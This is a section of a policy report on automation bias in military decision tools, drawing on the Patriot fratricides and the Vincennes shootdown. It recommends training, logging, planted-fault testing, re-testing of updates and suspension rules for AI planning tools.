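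In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how the Army came to rely on the system's automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him that the firing logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched it on in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles that arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Its apparent success made the Army complacent, and the Army then cut crews' training and experience, although Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on automation in this way.

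### The two Patriot shootdowns

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The descent matched the computer's criteria, which covered such missiles worldwide rather than just those Iraq might have.

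The crew sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its transponder had lost power without alerting the airmen. The battery couldn't use a second type of challenge because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the missile they launched killed both airmen.

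The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Breaking Defense says Patriot batteries were firing automatically at the time, but according to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile. If the inquiry is right, requiring human approval did not prevent the shootdown. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the US finding that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

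After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. About ten days later, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted the batteries to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once.

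A launcher fired a missile at a ballistic missile that did not exist. It hit a US Navy F-18 instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". He also doubts that anyone knows how much training is adequate, because people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then taking over within a minute. His account vindicates his own warnings, which is a reason for some caution, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, also criticised the training. The board called for operators to have more control.

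The panel's figures also show how a very accurate system can still be dangerous. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If each sortie counts as one chance for a mistake, the system fired on about 0.005 per cent of friendly flights. Yet two of its 11 targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. A crew told only that the system almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile would be far too confident in the system's recommendations to fire.

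After the second accident, the Air Force overcorrected by taking away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, which Hawley calls lucky. The panel judged that at least eight of the nine missile engagements had succeeded, so switching off the system could also have led to deaths.

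### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had accurately tracked the airliner climbing normally inside a civil air corridor. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in his review that Aegis couldn't identify aircraft types, so the crew had to do it, although Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian.

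The mistake began when an operator checking the airliner's transponder code left his equipment aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds after the plane had moved on. The equipment probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and he announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. One officer suggested that it might be an airliner, but nobody else objected.

When the airliner was between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, another operator began to report that it was descending, although his screen would have shown it climbing. The air-warfare officer beside the captain had the same figures on his console but didn't look. He told investigators that he "reacted to people" he thought were reliable. Captain Will Rogers was busy with the gunboats and had known of the possible threat for about four minutes when he decided to fire. The airliner was then at about 13,000 feet.

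Medical officers who advised the investigation suggested that stress had led the operator to distort the data to fit the attack he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment". A later explanation is that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy jet. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, when Rogers asked about the old number, the crew correctly told him that the aircraft using it was descending. The official investigation found that no two aircraft had shared the airliner's new number, but this doesn't rule out confusion over the old one.

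The crew trusted a code that belonged to another aircraft, then trusted each other. They didn't consider Aegis's altitude figure and reject it, so their error was not ordinary algorithm aversion. Carlson, who commanded the nearby USS *Sides*, correctly judged the contact to be an airliner, but kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that Aegis had a better picture.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. The general in charge of Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought it was probably not decisive, since the aircraft was approaching and not answering warnings. Rogers had also moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and given that post to an inexperienced officer, which removed a check on the reports. The ship had trained with this arrangement, but not under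 conditions like these.

### Ding's case against the training explanation

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that such explanations start too late, and he traces both disasters to the way the Pentagon bought software. Under the "waterfall" method, officials fixed the requirements first, contractors wrote the program, and users tried it near the end, when major changes were too expensive.

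The Aegis display gave an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, told Ding that he had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s, at one point screaming at his boss. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. Ding doubts that better crews would have helped much, because the crews had so little time and information.

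This is persuasive about the displays. An arrow pointing up beside Flight 655 would have been much harder to misread than a column of changing numbers, and a warning that ready launchers would fire might have saved the F-18. But the Patriot evidence also supports training. If testers knew about the fault, a short lesson could have warned crews before the software could be changed. The British finding that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado suggests that waiting briefly was a useful alternative to firing, although it would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

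Ding's example of good development is the flight-planning software the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. Ding accepts that one 17-day mission provides little evidence about accident rates.

Hawley agrees with much of this, listing better development as one of three requirements for safe use, alongside expert crews and an acceptance that the system makes mistakes. A buyer can require developers to work with users from the start, but a brigade that receives a finished planning tool can only change how it trains and supervises its staff.

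### What to train

Training should start by showing users the tool's failures. Hawley criticises the Army's emphasis on set drills and recommends "tough cases" that force crews to understand the system. Crews handled unexpected events as badly as the software did, and in operational tests of later Patriot upgrades such events still led to incidents like those of 2003. For a planning tool, instructors can use real faults found in its accreditation tests, such as a fuel total that omits the return journey. They should also show surprising plans that were right, because officers who see only failures may learn to reject anything unusual.

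Staff must also practise planning by hand. Automation gives people less practice at the job they have to take over when it fails. An earlier example shows how much this can matter. In it, 5 per cent of the tool's plans were faulty, reviewers accepted a quarter of the faulty ones, and they rejected one sound plan in eight. With staff who got 10 per cent of their replacement plans wrong, 2.8 per cent of the plans in use were faulty. If their own skill declines until 30 per cent of the replacements are wrong, the figure becomes

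0.0125 + 0.15625 × 0.30 = 5.9 per cent

That is worse than using every plan unread, in which case 5 per cent of the plans used would be faulty. The two approaches put equal numbers of faulty plans into use when 24 per cent of the replacements are wrong. A unit can estimate its own error rate by having the staff plan one problem a week without the tool and asking an outside officer to grade the results. Measuring the rate well would take months, but the practice is useful in itself.

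Certification should depend on finding deliberately planted faults, not on attending a course. Before 2003, Patriot crews qualified largely by completing drills correctly. A better test would give a planning crew ten plans with planted faults, mixed with sound ones, and require the crew to catch at least eight. A crew that catches 90 per cent of faults in the long run would pass about 93 per cent of the time, and one that catches 60 per cent would pass about 17 per cent of the time. With only four faults and a pass mark of three, the weaker crew would pass almost half the time. The test should also limit how many sound plans the crew may reject.

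Crews should take the test together, in the posts they will fill, and repeat it when key members leave. Hawley says Patriot operators moved on before they became proficient. DOT&E found in 2010, seven years after the shootdowns, that Patriot's complexity still exceeded its operators' training and capabilities.

### Whether AI education works

There is some evidence that teaching people about automation bias partly reduces it. In the simulated-flight experiment by Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues, described in the previous section, such training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is plausible, because a warning to check the computer's advice gives people something to do when advice appears but doesn't tell them what to look for when the computer gives none.

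Experiencing software failures in training may work better than being warned about them. In a 2008 experiment by the psychologists Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not, but the training did not prevent people from following a wrong diagnosis. The experiment was small and did not involve soldiers or language models.

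The evidence for general education about AI is weaker, because the aircraft experiments compared people who already differed and taught none of them about AI. Warnings may also make people trust AI too little, as perhaps happened with the Australian trainees who ignored an AI's labels. Certificates only record attendance, so to find out whether a course works, a headquarters could randomly assign half its officers to take it this month and half next month, then give everyone the same seeded faults between the two sessions.

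### What to log and how to read it

Once a tool is in service, the staff should record each request, the tool's version, its advice, every change to the plan, who approved the plan and when that person opened it. An officer may rewrite half a plan before approving it, which would look like full agreement with the tool if the log recorded only "approved".

The override rate is the share of plans that reviewers reject. A low rate may mean a good tool or an inattentive staff. As the report's first example showed, a careful staff and a careless one can reject the same number of plans. To tell them apart, an experienced officer has to grade a random sample of both approved and rejected plans without knowing which were approved.

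Review times have similar problems. A window can stay open for 20 minutes while the officer is at lunch, so a long time doesn't prove that anyone read the plan. A very short time is more informative. If a plan takes at least three minutes to read and an officer approved it in 40 seconds, the officer didn't review it properly, unless they had already seen an earlier version. Supervisors should look at the share of such approvals, because an average can hide them. They should not reward longer times, or officers will leave windows open.

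A unit can measure how often its reviewers accept faulty plans by occasionally planting faults itself. If it plants two a week, it will have 26 results each quarter. Suppose reviewers normally accept 25 per cent of the faulty plans, and the unit investigates whenever they accept 11 or more of the 26. It will raise a false alarm in about 4 per cent of quarters. If the acceptance rate doubles to 50 per cent, the unit has about an 84 per cent chance of detecting the change within one quarter. Smaller increases will take longer to detect.

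Planted faults must never reach the troops. The software should block any plan containing one from leaving the review system, whoever approves it, and tell the reviewer about the fault as soon as the decision is final. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted faults, and planting should stop during real emergencies. The rules should also require officers to report every fault as if it were real. Otherwise, someone who notices an impossible bridge crossing may assume it is another test and say nothing.

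### Re-testing and suspension

An update can make a tool more dangerous without changing its test score. Suppose the old and new versions each solve 95 of 100 test problems, but the new one fixes four old failures and introduces four others. Staff have learned to look for the old failures and don't know about the new ones. Testers should run both versions on the same secret problems and list every result that changed. If improvements and failures were equally likely, the chance that at least eight of nine changed results would be worse is only about 2 per cent.

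How much to re-test should depend on what changed. After a correction to a map symbol, testers might repeat a few dozen problems. A new language model needs the full accreditation test, followed by a short trial with the staff, because a more fluent model may persuade them more easily. Running the same ten requests every morning and comparing the plans would reveal some changes that a vendor makes without notice. Testers should compare routes and quantities rather than sentences, because a language model's wording varies even when the model hasn't changed.

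Commanders should decide in advance what will make them restrict or suspend a tool. In the heat of an operation, they may dismiss one failure as bad luck or abandon a good tool because of it. These rules use the log and the planted faults together:

| What the unit sees | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer overrides, and reviewers still catch planted faults | The tool has improved | Continue |
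| Fewer overrides, and reviewers miss more planted faults | The staff are checking less | Keep the tool, add a second reviewer and retrain |
| More overrides, mostly of sound plans | The staff distrust the tool | Show them its record and practise on difficult sound plans |
| More overrides, mostly of faulty plans | The tool or its data has got worse | Suspend it for that task and re-test |
| A new version without notice | Nobody has tested what the staff are using | Suspend it until testers have checked it |
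| A serious fault in an order already sent | Both tool and review failed | Warn the troops, suspend similar tasks and investigate |

A numerical limit helps detect slower declines. If 5 per cent of a tool's plans are normally faulty, the chance of four or more faulty plans in a sample of 20 is about 1.6 per cent. Finding four is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate, though a unit that checks a new sample every week will get an occasional false alarm.

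A suspension should cover only the affected task where possible. A fault in river-crossing plans is no reason to stop using the tool for routine resupply, and the Patriot case shows the harm a blanket restriction can do. The order should name the person who can lift the suspension and the test the tool must pass first.

### What the rules require

Commanders must follow the law of armed conflict whatever software they use, but that law sets no limits on automation bias. Five sets of rules or talks deal more specifically with the use of military AI or autonomous weapons.

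| Rule or process | Whom it binds | Does it cover planning tools? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Nobody in law; states endorse it voluntarily | Yes | Training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias |
| DoD Directive 3000.09 (reissued 2023) | The US defence department | No, only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Trained operators, understandable displays and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force |
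| UK JSP 936 (2024) | The British defence ministry and its projects | Yes | User testing and acceptance criteria for human factors |
| NATO's revised AI strategy (2024) | Nobody in law; members make a political commitment | Yes | Responsible use, including human oversight and steps against unintended bias |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | No | States are still negotiating |

The Political Declaration addresses automation bias most directly. The United States launched it, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but it has no inspectors or penalties. NATO's principles are broad enough to cover over-trust, but each member must turn them into its own orders.

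The American directive and the British rules carry more force because officials have to follow them as internal policy, but each ministry can change its policy or grant exceptions. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from its high-level review, including human-supervised systems like Patriot that protect a base from sudden attack, though it still calls for their operators to be properly trained. Hawley observes that air-defence units worked for about 20 years under a similar demand for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. In practice, having somebody at the console was often enough to satisfy it.

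The American gap matters for planning tools because the directive doesn't cover software that writes courses of action, and the Pentagon's operational test manual excludes generative AI. Until the assessment framework that Congress has ordered is ready, no rule limits how many faults reviewers may miss when an American staff uses a chatbot to plan an operation.

The UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. As of October 2026, no treaty on autonomous weapons exists. The expert group must report to a review conference due in November. Even if the talks produce a treaty, it would probably not cover tools that recommend plans but do not fire weapons.
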